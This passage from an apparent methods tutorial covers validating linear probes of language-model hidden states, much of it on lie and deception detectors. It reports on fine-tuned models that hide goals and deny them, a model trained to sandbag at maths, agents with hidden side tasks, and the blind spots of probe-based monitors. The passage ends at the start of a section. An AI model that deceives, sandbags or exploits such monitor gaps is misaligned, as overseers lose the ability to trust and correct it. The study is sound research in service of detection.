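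Noël gives a formula for random directions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average states of the two test classes, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within them. A random direction of length 1 captures on average $\|\delta\|^2/d$ of the squared difference and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ of the variance, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The number of dimensions cancels:

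$$E[d'^2]\approx\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

If the classes differ by 4 standard deviations along one line, and the other 4,095 dimensions contain only noise of the same size, a random direction typically has a $d'$ of 4/64 = 0.06 and an AUROC barely different from 0.5. If the difference is large compared with the total variance, a random direction does much better. For the evaluation-awareness prompts, Noël's formula predicted an average single-layer AUROC of 0.570, and the measured average was 0.599. (These values count separation in either direction, since a random direction has no correct sign.)

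He then used this idea to re-examine scores that Manek had published for four Qwen2.5 models, measured as the distance of AUROC from 0.5. Manek's direction was the average difference between 204 pairs of prompts. Noël flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, which removes the direction's meaning, and kept the pooling and the search over layers. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats, so Noël computed the floor for both, which gave eight comparisons.

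The meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published values. They exceeded the published values in two comparisons, both for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the floors were 0.220 and 0.203 and the published score was 0.190. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 exceeded the floor in one format (0.148) by about two standard deviations, but was nearly equal to the floor in the other (0.206). No model's score exceeded its floor by two standard deviations in both formats.

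Selection among noisy layers can't explain most of this. With 400 test prompts split equally, the standard error is 0.029, and the best of 36 independent layers, counting either sign, would average only 0.07 away from 0.5. The floors are two to three times as far from 0.5 because the test compared multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which differ in so many ways that arbitrary directions separate them. More prompts of the same kind would not lower the floors much. Noël's result shows that these scores are weak evidence that the models represent being tested, but he does not conclude that they fail to represent it. The result covers four small models from one family.

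Yen's results show how much the two kinds of test can differ. He applied his probe to statements in which Qwen2.5-7B had either corrected an altered year in a biography or copied it. The probe's best AUROC over the layers was 0.98, and shuffling the labels 2,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Yet at that layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

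The random directions came from three distributions: one uniform over all directions, one with the covariance of the training states, and one with the covariance of the tested states. After correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer's direction beat the random ones, and only for the first two distributions. The third is the hardest to beat because its directions follow the axes along which the tested statements vary most.

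### Why selection sometimes costs almost nothing

How much selection inflates a probe's score varies widely between studies. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B for ones where distances between the internal states for demographic groups matched differences between the groups' survey answers. Most of these locations were attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. When the groups were shuffled, the best of 1,024 heads reached a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 in one search out of 20.

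To measure the inflation, he chose the head on three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth, and separately chose it on half of the groups and scored it on the other half. The last column gives the range of the two results:

| Groups defined by | Best head, selected and scored on the same data | Scored on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
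| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The weakest relationship shrank by the largest percentage. Using different halves of the race-and-religion groups also led to different heads being selected, as happens when chance determines which head scores highest.

In *Character Information in Language Models*, by contrast, choosing the best of the 12 layers on the test folds would have added at most 0.019 to the accuracies. With 800 examples per task, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.018. Choosing the best of 12 independent, equally good layers would therefore inflate its accuracy by no more than about 0.03 on average. The inflation should be smaller here, because the layers of one model are far from independent.

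Selection could inflate Sadeghi and Becker's AUROCs even less, since they fixed the layer in advance and searched only over the regularization setting $\lambda$. Neighbouring values of $\lambda$ give similar directions and so make similar errors. The AUROCs were also close to 1, where they vary less by chance. With 50 texts per class, the standard error is about 0.020 at an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.058 at 0.5. This would explain why choosing $\lambda$ on separate data hardly changed their results.

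Selecting the best-scoring option inflates its score most when a researcher compares many options on few test examples, the options make different errors, and the real differences between them are small. A search over 1,024 heads with a few dozen groups meets all of these conditions. When one layer is much better than the rest, selecting it barely inflates its score.

### Test data from the same source

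Clean splits and separate selection data do not help if the training and test texts share a feature that the researcher never varies. If one language model writes all the stories about honesty and deception from one template, the held-out stories have the same stock phrases as the training stories, and a probe that detects those phrases will pass the test.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) is a partial example. They built probes for four states, such as wellbeing and interest, in eight models. Each direction came from answers that the model gave under two instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. In one validation test, they asked the model to continue conversations, for example, "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, deleted the instruction, and scored the new responses. Responses meant to show more of the state scored higher in all 32 combinations of model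 and state, and the difference was significant in 31.

The test provides some evidence, because the conversations were new and the probe's input did not include the instruction. But the training and test texts both came from a model instructed to act out a state, so a probe for exaggerated cheerfulness would also have passed. Conversations in which happiness or sadness arises without an instruction would better test whether the probe measures the state itself.

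Test labels can also share a source with the training texts. A researcher might write a description of sycophancy, have a language model turn it into instructions that produce the training texts, and give the same description to a judge model that labels the test texts. If the description confuses sycophancy with politeness, the direction and the labels will have the same error. If the judge mislabels one text in five, always because the text is polite, a probe that has learned the judge's rule will agree with the judge on every test text but be correct on only 80% of them. Testing the probe on more texts labelled by the same judge would not reveal these errors.

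Yen faced this problem when he compared his probe with an NLI model, a classifier that predicts whether one text contradicts another. The same NLI model had produced the original labels, so he called a comparison on those labels circular. He relabeled the statements with a simple rule, counting a statement as a correction if it contains the original year and as a copy if it contains the altered one. The NLI model still reached an AUROC of 0.998. Yen warns that this mainly shows how easy the contrast is for an NLI model, because a changed year is a plain contradiction.

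### Naming a direction after its top examples

Researchers often interpret a principal component by reading the texts that it ranks highest and choosing a name that fits them. If they then cite the same texts as evidence for the name, the argument is circular. Some name nearly always fits, even if the direction is random. Suppose each of 100 themes appears in a random tenth of the texts. Among the 20 texts that a random direction ranks highest, a given theme appears in two on average and has a 1.1% chance of appearing in six or more. We should therefore expect about one of the 100 themes to appear at least three times as often as usual, and a researcher who reads those 20 texts is likely to take it for the direction's meaning.

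To test the name given to a probe, researchers should choose new texts from the whole range of scores and have them rated by people who do not know the scores. Reading only top-ranked texts also misses texts that contain the theme but score low.

### Checking a probe against what the model reports

A researcher can check a wellbeing probe by asking the model how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9 and comparing the rating with the probe's score. The rating seems to provide independent evidence. Martorell and Bianchi tested how such ratings relate to their probes' scores in 100 conversations per model, reading each probe before and after the question.

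The relationship between the probe score and the rating depended heavily on when the score was measured. When it was measured on the preceding response, an increase of one standard deviation in the score went with an increase of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the concept. When it was measured at the token where the model starts its answer, the increase in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. The question also shifted the probe score at that token by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much.

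The model computes its rating from the state at the token where the answer starts. A researcher who reads the probe at that token is comparing two quantities computed from the same vector, which the rating question has already changed. Some agreement is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence that the probe measured anything in the conversation. The agreement was also not specific to the concept, since the rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

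If one study uses ratings to validate a probe and another uses that probe to validate the ratings, neither study has independent evidence. Martorell and Bianchi avoided this circularity by validating their probes without the ratings, so they could then use the probes to evaluate the ratings.

### A probe's response to its own steering vector

Another apparent test is to add a steering vector to the hidden state and check whether the probe score rises. The result follows from the definition of the score. For a steering vector $v$ of length 1 and a strength $\alpha$:

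$$w^\top(h+\alpha v)=w^\top h+\alpha\,w^\top v$$

The score changes by $\alpha$ times the cosine between the probe and the steering vector, regardless of the text or what the model has learned. If the steering vector is the probe's own direction, the change is exactly $\alpha$. The invented truth probe from the beginning, with $w$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), gave "Rome is in Norway" a score of −0.6. Adding $5w$ to the sentence's hidden state raises the score to 4.4, well above the score of every true statement in the example, though the sentence is still false. The score would also rise by 5 if $w$ were a random unit vector.

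Reading the probe at a later layer does not fully solve the problem, because part of the added vector usually remains in the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to one of nine sentences in a prompt and trained a probe to identify the sentence from the last token, many layers later. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. An untrained network has not learned any concepts, so a detectable trace of an added vector is not evidence of a concept.

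The score becomes informative again if the researcher saves the steered model's text and runs it through the model without steering. The added vector is then gone, so the score can rise only if the text itself has changed.

### Keeping the test separate

To prevent leakage, both members of a pair have to be on the same side of the split, as do all paraphrases of a statement and all texts about the same question or by the same writer. The character study grouped its folds by word, so no word appeared in both the training and the test data. If a study uses several templates, testing on each one after training on the others shows whether the probe depends on the templates' wording.

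To choose settings and estimate performance with the same limited dataset, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which consists of two loops. Suppose there are 32 layers and three pooling rules, or 96 settings:

1. Divide the groups of texts into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four into inner folds. Train each of the 96 settings on three of them, score it on the fourth, and rotate.
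3. Choose the setting with the best average, retrain it on all four folds, and score it once on the outer fold.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

In nested cross-validation, the researcher chooses each setting without using the outer fold on which it is tested. With 5 outer folds, 4 inner folds and 96 settings, this takes 5 × 4 × 96 = 1,920 fits in the inner loops and 5 in the outer loop. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles raises the total to about 1.9 million fits. That is manageable for a mean difference but may be too slow for a trained classifier, in which case the researcher can test fewer settings.

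The selected layer may differ in each of the five outer folds, so the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including layer selection. It doesn't precisely measure how well any one layer works. Averaging also can't correct a problem that all folds share, such as a common template or a biased judge.

Decisions about the analysis, like the choice of layer, should not be tested on the same data used to make them. Noël describes two of his own mistakes. He had recommended leaving out the first and last layers because the results looked better without them. When he tested this on new prompts, the 95% interval for the change in reliability ran from −0.283 to +0.244, and he withdrew the recommendation. In another analysis, a result of 0.700 missed his threshold of 0.75. After seeing the data, he chose a different measure and a new threshold, which reversed the verdict. He then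 went back to a threshold set before the analysis.

Researchers can prevent this by writing down the layer, pooling rule, estimator, sign and success criterion before testing. Yen decided in advance that his probe had to beat the random and shuffled probes at half or more of the layers. It did not, so he rejected the claim that most layers carry the signal, even though several AUROCs were above 0.85. Researchers who did not fix a setting beforehand can at least disclose that. Rubin and colleagues disclose that they chose their main setting after looking at the full range of results, and they warn against treating their error bars as three independent experiments.

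Sometimes researchers don't need to select anything. Discover quotes a recommendation from Kriegeskorte and colleagues to report all brain locations equally and account for the number of tests. For probes, this means publishing a plot of performance at every layer, with the chance level marked.

The final test set should come from a different source than the data used to build the probe, with different writers, templates and labels. The researcher should score the probe on it only once, after settling every other choice. The set doesn't need to be very large, since with 200 texts per class and an AUROC of 0.90, the 95% interval is about 0.03 on either side. If the researcher changes the layer after a disappointing result and tests again, the set has become selection data, and the next version of the probe needs a new test set.

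## Does the probe read the concept, or something that goes with it?

A lie-detection dataset might instruct the model to be honest in half of its examples and to lie in the other half. A probe trained on this dataset could learn to recognize either false answers or the instruction to lie. Its held-out score would be the same either way, because the instruction matches the label in the test examples too.

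If the two classes are equally large and a yes-or-no confound agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the texts, a probe that reads only the confound has an AUROC of

$$q^2+\tfrac12\cdot2q(1-q)=q$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the positive text has the confound, and the second counts ties as half a win. With 95% agreement, the probe scores 0.95 without any information about the concept. Its score drops to 0.5 on new texts where the confound is unrelated to the label, and to 0.05 where the relationship reverses. To check for this, researchers can measure how well the confound alone predicts the label within the dataset, or score the probe on texts that break the link between the two.

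### Control tasks and selectivity

A part-of-speech probe can use grammatical information in a word's hidden state, or it can identify the word and memorize its usual tag. To measure how easily a probe could memorize tags, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

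These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, in percent:

| Probe | Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The neural network could have memorized nearly all of those tags, although that doesn't prove it did. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real tags hardly changed (97.2%) while its selectivity rose to 16.6, so most of the extra capacity had only helped it memorize.

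Selectivity also reverses the ranking of the two layers. Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate, but probes on the second are 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe can use the word's identity as a shortcut.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the control task does not resemble natural language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity conflicts with other evidence. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The conflict may arise because accuracy on random tags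 depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, since states that identify words clearly make memorization easier.

Control tasks are less useful for mean-difference directions. Researchers often compute such a direction from one set of prompts and score it on another without further fitting. If they gave the second set random labels, the direction would score about 0.5 whatever it measures. Selectivity would then be the AUROC minus 0.5, which adds no information. A mean difference also has no hidden units to remove. Noël therefore adapts control tasks by keeping the procedure and randomizing the labels that define the direction, which produces the chance floors described earlier.

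Probes that give one score per text need another change to the control. Most texts, unlike words, appear only once, so a probe can't carry a text's random label over to new examples. The control has to use something that recurs, such as a topic, template or position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies such a control to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position.

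One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position still predicts them. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore can't explain their scores, but another property that varies among states at the same position could.

### What the words alone reveal

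A surface baseline checks for shortcuts more directly, by predicting the label without hidden states. Noël applied one to the 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness had used to score their directions. A classifier given only the counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, and the word counts averaged 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words such as "choice", "would" and "say" predicted a test, while "write", "message" and "me" predicted ordinary use.

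Any direction correlated with the format or source of the prompts would therefore separate them. This is a second reason, besides the chance floors, that Noël treats high scores on these prompts as weak evidence. He does not conclude that word counts work better than the probes, because the word-count classifier learned from the labels of these same prompts, while the directions came from other prompts. The same problem appears in a set of harmful and harmless requests from refusal research, where word counts also reached 0.993 and length alone reached 0.799.

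A sound dataset can have a high surface baseline. Reviews express sentiment in words, so word counts will predict sentiment however well a model represents it. Tests often have a distinctive format too, and a model that recognizes them might do so from that format. But these 400 prompts can't show whether a direction would also respond to a test that reads like an ordinary request. There may also be a confound when the baseline is low, since word counts ignore word order and most of a text's meaning.

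### A small model as a baseline

A small language model can pick up cues that word counts miss. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used one to check a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The 100 prompts included requests such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama answered 58 of them and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. The probe used the hidden state just before the response to predict whether Llama would answer or ask a question, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866.

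The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama-3.2-1B, a model that never showed this behaviour. The labels still described what the 70B model had done, so the small model's probe could only be using information about the prompts, such as their ambiguity. Its margin over chance was 60% of that of the 70B model's probe, so much of the signal doesn't depend on the behaviour.

The remaining gap of about 14 points is harder to interpret. According to the paper, part of it may arise because the larger model reads the same prompts in more detail. A better control would be a large model that usually answers these prompts, such as DeepSeek-R1, which asked for clarification on only 4 of the 100. The sample is also small. If the two probes' errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 6 points.

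### Transfer to negated statements

Baselines only test for shortcuts that someone has thought of, so researchers can also test a probe on different data. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on one kind of simple statement and tested them on others. If a probe works on a new topic, that is good evidence that it doesn't rely on a shortcut specific to the old one, such as scoring statements about French cities higher. But it could still rely on a shortcut that works for both topics. For example, it could detect whether two words are associated, as a city is with its country and a Spanish word is with its translation.

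Negated statements reverse the link between association and truth, so a probe that measures only association would rank them in the wrong order. In 2023, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a related failure where "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" activate similar neurons, and a probe fails to distinguish lying from negation.

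### From prompted lies to trained lies

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published probes for deception. They trained the probes on the same true facts placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction differed between the two classes. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the probes were reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

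Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages among harmless responses. The code instead pooled all the tokens and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the correct threshold, the probes caught 73.2%. (The error affects only the threshold and leaves the AUROC unchanged.)

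They then compared lies that a prompt had asked for with lies that a model had learned in training. For the trained lies, they fine-tuned 13 models to act on a hidden belief or goal and deny it when asked. One of them treats every user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the models really held these beliefs, the researchers looked for them in the models' written reasoning. These are the median results for three detectors, each retrained for every model:

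| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's method is close to chance at its chosen threshold, but its AUROC is 0.75, so it still ranks many trained lies above honest answers. Part of the drop therefore comes from a threshold that doesn't suit the new data.

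The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the model to lie about gender instead of training it to, Apollo's method was still near chance. It seems unable to detect this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted lies, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its failure on the trained ones.

The labels are also uncertain, because a model trained to deny something may come to believe its denial or may deny it as a reflex. A perfect lie detector would then appear to fail, since it would not flag the denial as a lie. Checking the models' reasoning reduces this risk but limits the test to beliefs that the models write down.

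### Separating truth from compliance

A drop in transfer shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier lie-detection probes on data where truth and a suspected confound imply opposite labels, to find out which one the probes respond to.

Von Klinski and colleagues began with 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked each one questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. The ordinary assistant gave true answers to the same questions. Most probes separated the two sets of answers well, but the system prompt, which sets the model's role, also perfectly predicted whether an answer was labelled true or false. They therefore placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt and scored them again.

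They also built three smaller datasets:

- *Likelihood.* The prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model considers the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", and who may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

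The table shows how well six of the eight earlier probes and the study's own rank true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, measured by AUROC.

| Training data of the probe | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Apollo: instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
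| Apollo: role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| PCA on honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The study's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

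All six earlier probes score below chance on the compliance dataset, some close to zero, but they could still contain information about truth. Suppose a probe's score is $a\,t+b\,c$, where $t$ is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and $c$ is +1 for compliant answers and −1 for others. In the compliance dataset, $c=-t$, so the score becomes $(a-b)\,t$. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore means only that compliance affects the score more than truth does. In ordinary data, true answers usually comply with instructions, so the score becomes $(a+b)\,t$ and the probe looks excellent.

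von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three smaller datasets are unsurprising, because its training data were designed to break the same links. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence, since its training examples contained no personas.

They call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even if it fits the persona, so a probe that follows the persona's beliefs fails the test. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to protect users from false information. But a researcher who wants to know whether a role-playing model "believes" its claims could find the same low score interesting.

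### When the text doesn't reveal the lie

Some deception is visible in the transcript, and a probe may detect only those visible signs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that deceive under pressure, the probes used hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini. GLM had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so the probes could only respond to what was in the transcripts. They still detected falsification (false claims) with an AUROC of 0.979.

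The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught just 56.8% of positive transcripts at a threshold with 2% false positives on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC would correspond to detecting about 71% at 1% false positives. Some harmless turns may have scored unusually high, or the neutral turns may have differed from the negative examples used to compute the AUROC.

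Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on lies that a reader could not identify from the text. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all from other models, in which the context shows whether the final answer is true. They cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues, as suggesting that models may represent deception along many directions at once. Some of their probes therefore combine many tokens and layers instead of reading a single direction.

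The probes detected agents' hidden side tasks with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, so most of what the probes detected was probably visible in the text.

The stronger test used fine-tuned models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. In one comparison, two models denied having a goal that only one of them had. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But each class came from a different model, so the probe might have detected some other difference between the models.

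Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. Here the model stays the same but the denied goal changes, so the probe might respond to the topic. Neither alternative alone explains both results, so the two comparisons are much more convincing together.

The probe was no better than the models' own answers. After a denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

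The probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal in that context, and report that the score rose to 0.93 after they included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but because they questioned the label only after the probe had failed, it needs evidence that doesn't come from the probe. They sought that evidence from a separate system trained to interpret hidden states.

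### The case for a narrow probe

A probe can be useful without measuring lying itself. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and may respond to something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. They argue that this can be enough because the ultimate aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. Their "strong hope" is that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They consider the weak hope plausible but think current methods are far from achieving the strong one.

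*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that flags when an AI agent is about to reveal a secret at another agent's request. The paper leaves open what the probe reads, but an operator could still use it to stop leaks in situations like those tested. The evidence covers only two models and six scenarios from one template. The leaks were exact copies of the secrets, so a text filter could also have caught them. A probe would be most useful for paraphrased leaks, which the paper did not test.

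A narrow probe is reliable only while its shortcut tracks the concept. If a company instructs a chatbot to mislead customers, the false answers comply with the instructions, so a monitor that detects non-compliance would miss them. False answers also comply with instructions in the compliance dataset, where some lie detectors ranked nearly all of them above true ones.

A monitor can also do less on its own when misbehaviour is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 73 deceptive and 999 honest responses in every 100,000. Only about 7% of its alerts will be correct, but checking the 1,072 flagged responses takes much less work than checking all 100,000.

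### Convergent and discriminant validity

Researchers need evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity to claim that a probe measures a concept. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske distinguished the two in 1959. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with independent measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it stays the same when only a neighbouring concept changes.

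To check a truth probe, a researcher could ask the model ten times, in neutral wording, whether each of 200 statements is true. If the probe measures what the model treats as true, its score should rise with the share of "yes" answers. The measure used for the check has to be independent of the probe. One of Apollo's probes and the PCA probe in the table above used almost the same contrast between honest and dishonest instructions. Both could have learned the same confound, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either one measures the concept.

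Discriminant tests are harder to design because they have to vary one concept while holding a closely related one fixed. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* proposes training detectors to distinguish forbidden from permitted disclosures of the same secret value, so that only permission differs. A probe for giving in to pressure should score the forbidden disclosure higher, while a probe that detects copying of secret-looking text should score both about equally.

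A probe can pass a convergent test but fail a discriminant one. For example, a wellbeing probe may reflect a general positive tone if it correlates at 0.5 with a model's ratings of its own wellbeing and just as strongly with the model's ratings of its interest.

### A small crossed dataset

In a crossed dataset, every value of the concept occurs with every value of the confound. Suppose a researcher suspects that a truth probe reads plausibility, meaning how believable a statement sounds to someone who doesn't know the answer. Four statements about botany cover all the combinations:

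| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | Botanically, a grape is a berry. | Botanically, a banana is a berry. |
| False | Botanically, a strawberry is a berry. | Botanically, a carrot is a berry. |

The statements differ only in the name of the plant. A full dataset might have 25 such groups on different topics, for a total of 100 statements. People who don't know the answers should rate plausibility, and the researcher should drop any group in which the model gets a fact wrong when asked neutrally. Plausibility as rated by people differs from the probability that the model assigns to a statement. A model that has learned that bananas are berries may assign that statement a high probability even if the raters find it implausible, so testing for likelihood would require a separate contrast.

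The researcher then scores all the statements with the finished probe and compares the four averages. The table shows four invented patterns, assuming normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group:

| What the probe reads | True, plausible | True, implausible | False, plausible | False, implausible | AUROC: grape vs carrot type | AUROC: banana vs strawberry type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
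| Truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Plausibility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Only truths that sound plausible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

An ordinary dataset consists mostly of plausible truths and implausible falsehoods, like the grape and carrot types. All four probes have the same AUROC on those. Comparing the banana and strawberry types shows whether truth or plausibility has more influence on a probe. That comparison can't distinguish the last two rows, so the researcher also needs the averages of all four groups.

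Two numbers summarize most of the pattern. Let $m$ be a group's average score, with $T$ and $F$ for true and false, and $P$ and $I$ for plausible and implausible:

$$\text{truth effect}=\frac{(m_{TP}-m_{FP})+(m_{TI}-m_{FI})}{2}$$

$$\text{plausibility effect}=\frac{(m_{TP}-m_{TI})+(m_{FP}-m_{FI})}{2}$$

A probe that reads truth should have a large truth effect and a plausibility effect close to zero. With 25 independent statements per group and a standard deviation of 0.5, each effect has a standard error of 0.1. A measured plausibility effect of zero would then have a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.2, so the actual plausibility effect could still be a fifth as large as the truth effect in the first row. With 100 statements per group, the interval would shrink to about ±0.1.

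The difference $(m_{TP}-m_{FP})-(m_{TI}-m_{FI})$ measures how much the truth effect depends on plausibility. It is 0 for the probe that reads both equally and 1 for the probe that reads only plausible truths. Its standard error is twice that of the truth effect, so detecting a difference of a given size takes four times as many statements.

The crossed statements must not influence the direction, layer or sign. A researcher can train a probe on crossed data to remove a known confound, but then needs new data to look for other confounds. Adding negation to the design would double the number of groups to eight, and crossing five yes-or-no confounds with truth would require 64.

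A probe can pass every planned test and still depend on a confound that none of the tests included. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had nearly perfect AUROCs in all three of the smaller datasets that von Klinski and colleagues built, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

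## Does the model use the direction that the probe reads?

A probe may read the intended concept from a direction that the model never uses. For example, suppose an invented model has hidden states with three numbers, and its later layers compute the log-odds of answering "true" as $2h_1+h_2$. If true and false statements differ by four standard deviations in $h_3$, a probe on $h_3$ has an AUROC of 0.998. But the formula doesn't include $h_3$, so changing $h_3$ cannot change the answer.

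A probe can read information that later layers don't use. That information may be left over from an earlier layer that did use it, or a block that computes something else may produce a by-product that happens to correlate with truth. Researchers therefore test whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

### Adding, removing and swapping

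The table shows three interventions on "Rome is in Norway", using the invented truth probe $w$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sentence's state is $h$ = (−1, 0, 2) and its score is −0.6.

| Intervention | New state | Example | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | $h+\alpha w$ | (0.2, 1.6, 2) for $\alpha=2$ | 1.4 |
| Removing | $h-(w^\top h)\,w$ | (−0.64, 0.48, 2) | 0 |
| Swapping | $h+(w^\top h'-w^\top h)\,w$ | (0.92, 2.56, 2), with $h'$ from "Ice is frozen water" | 2.6 |

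Adding the direction to the model's activations tests whether a push along it is enough to change the output, and removing the direction tests whether the output depends on it. Swapping replaces one text's score along the direction with the score the model produced for another text, so the score itself is realistic. Researchers can swap the whole activation instead, but that also changes everything else that differs between the two texts.

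Removing the direction sets every score to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If the scores normally range from 20 to 24, a score of zero may disrupt the model regardless of what the direction means. Setting every score to the average instead avoids this problem.

### Amnesic probing

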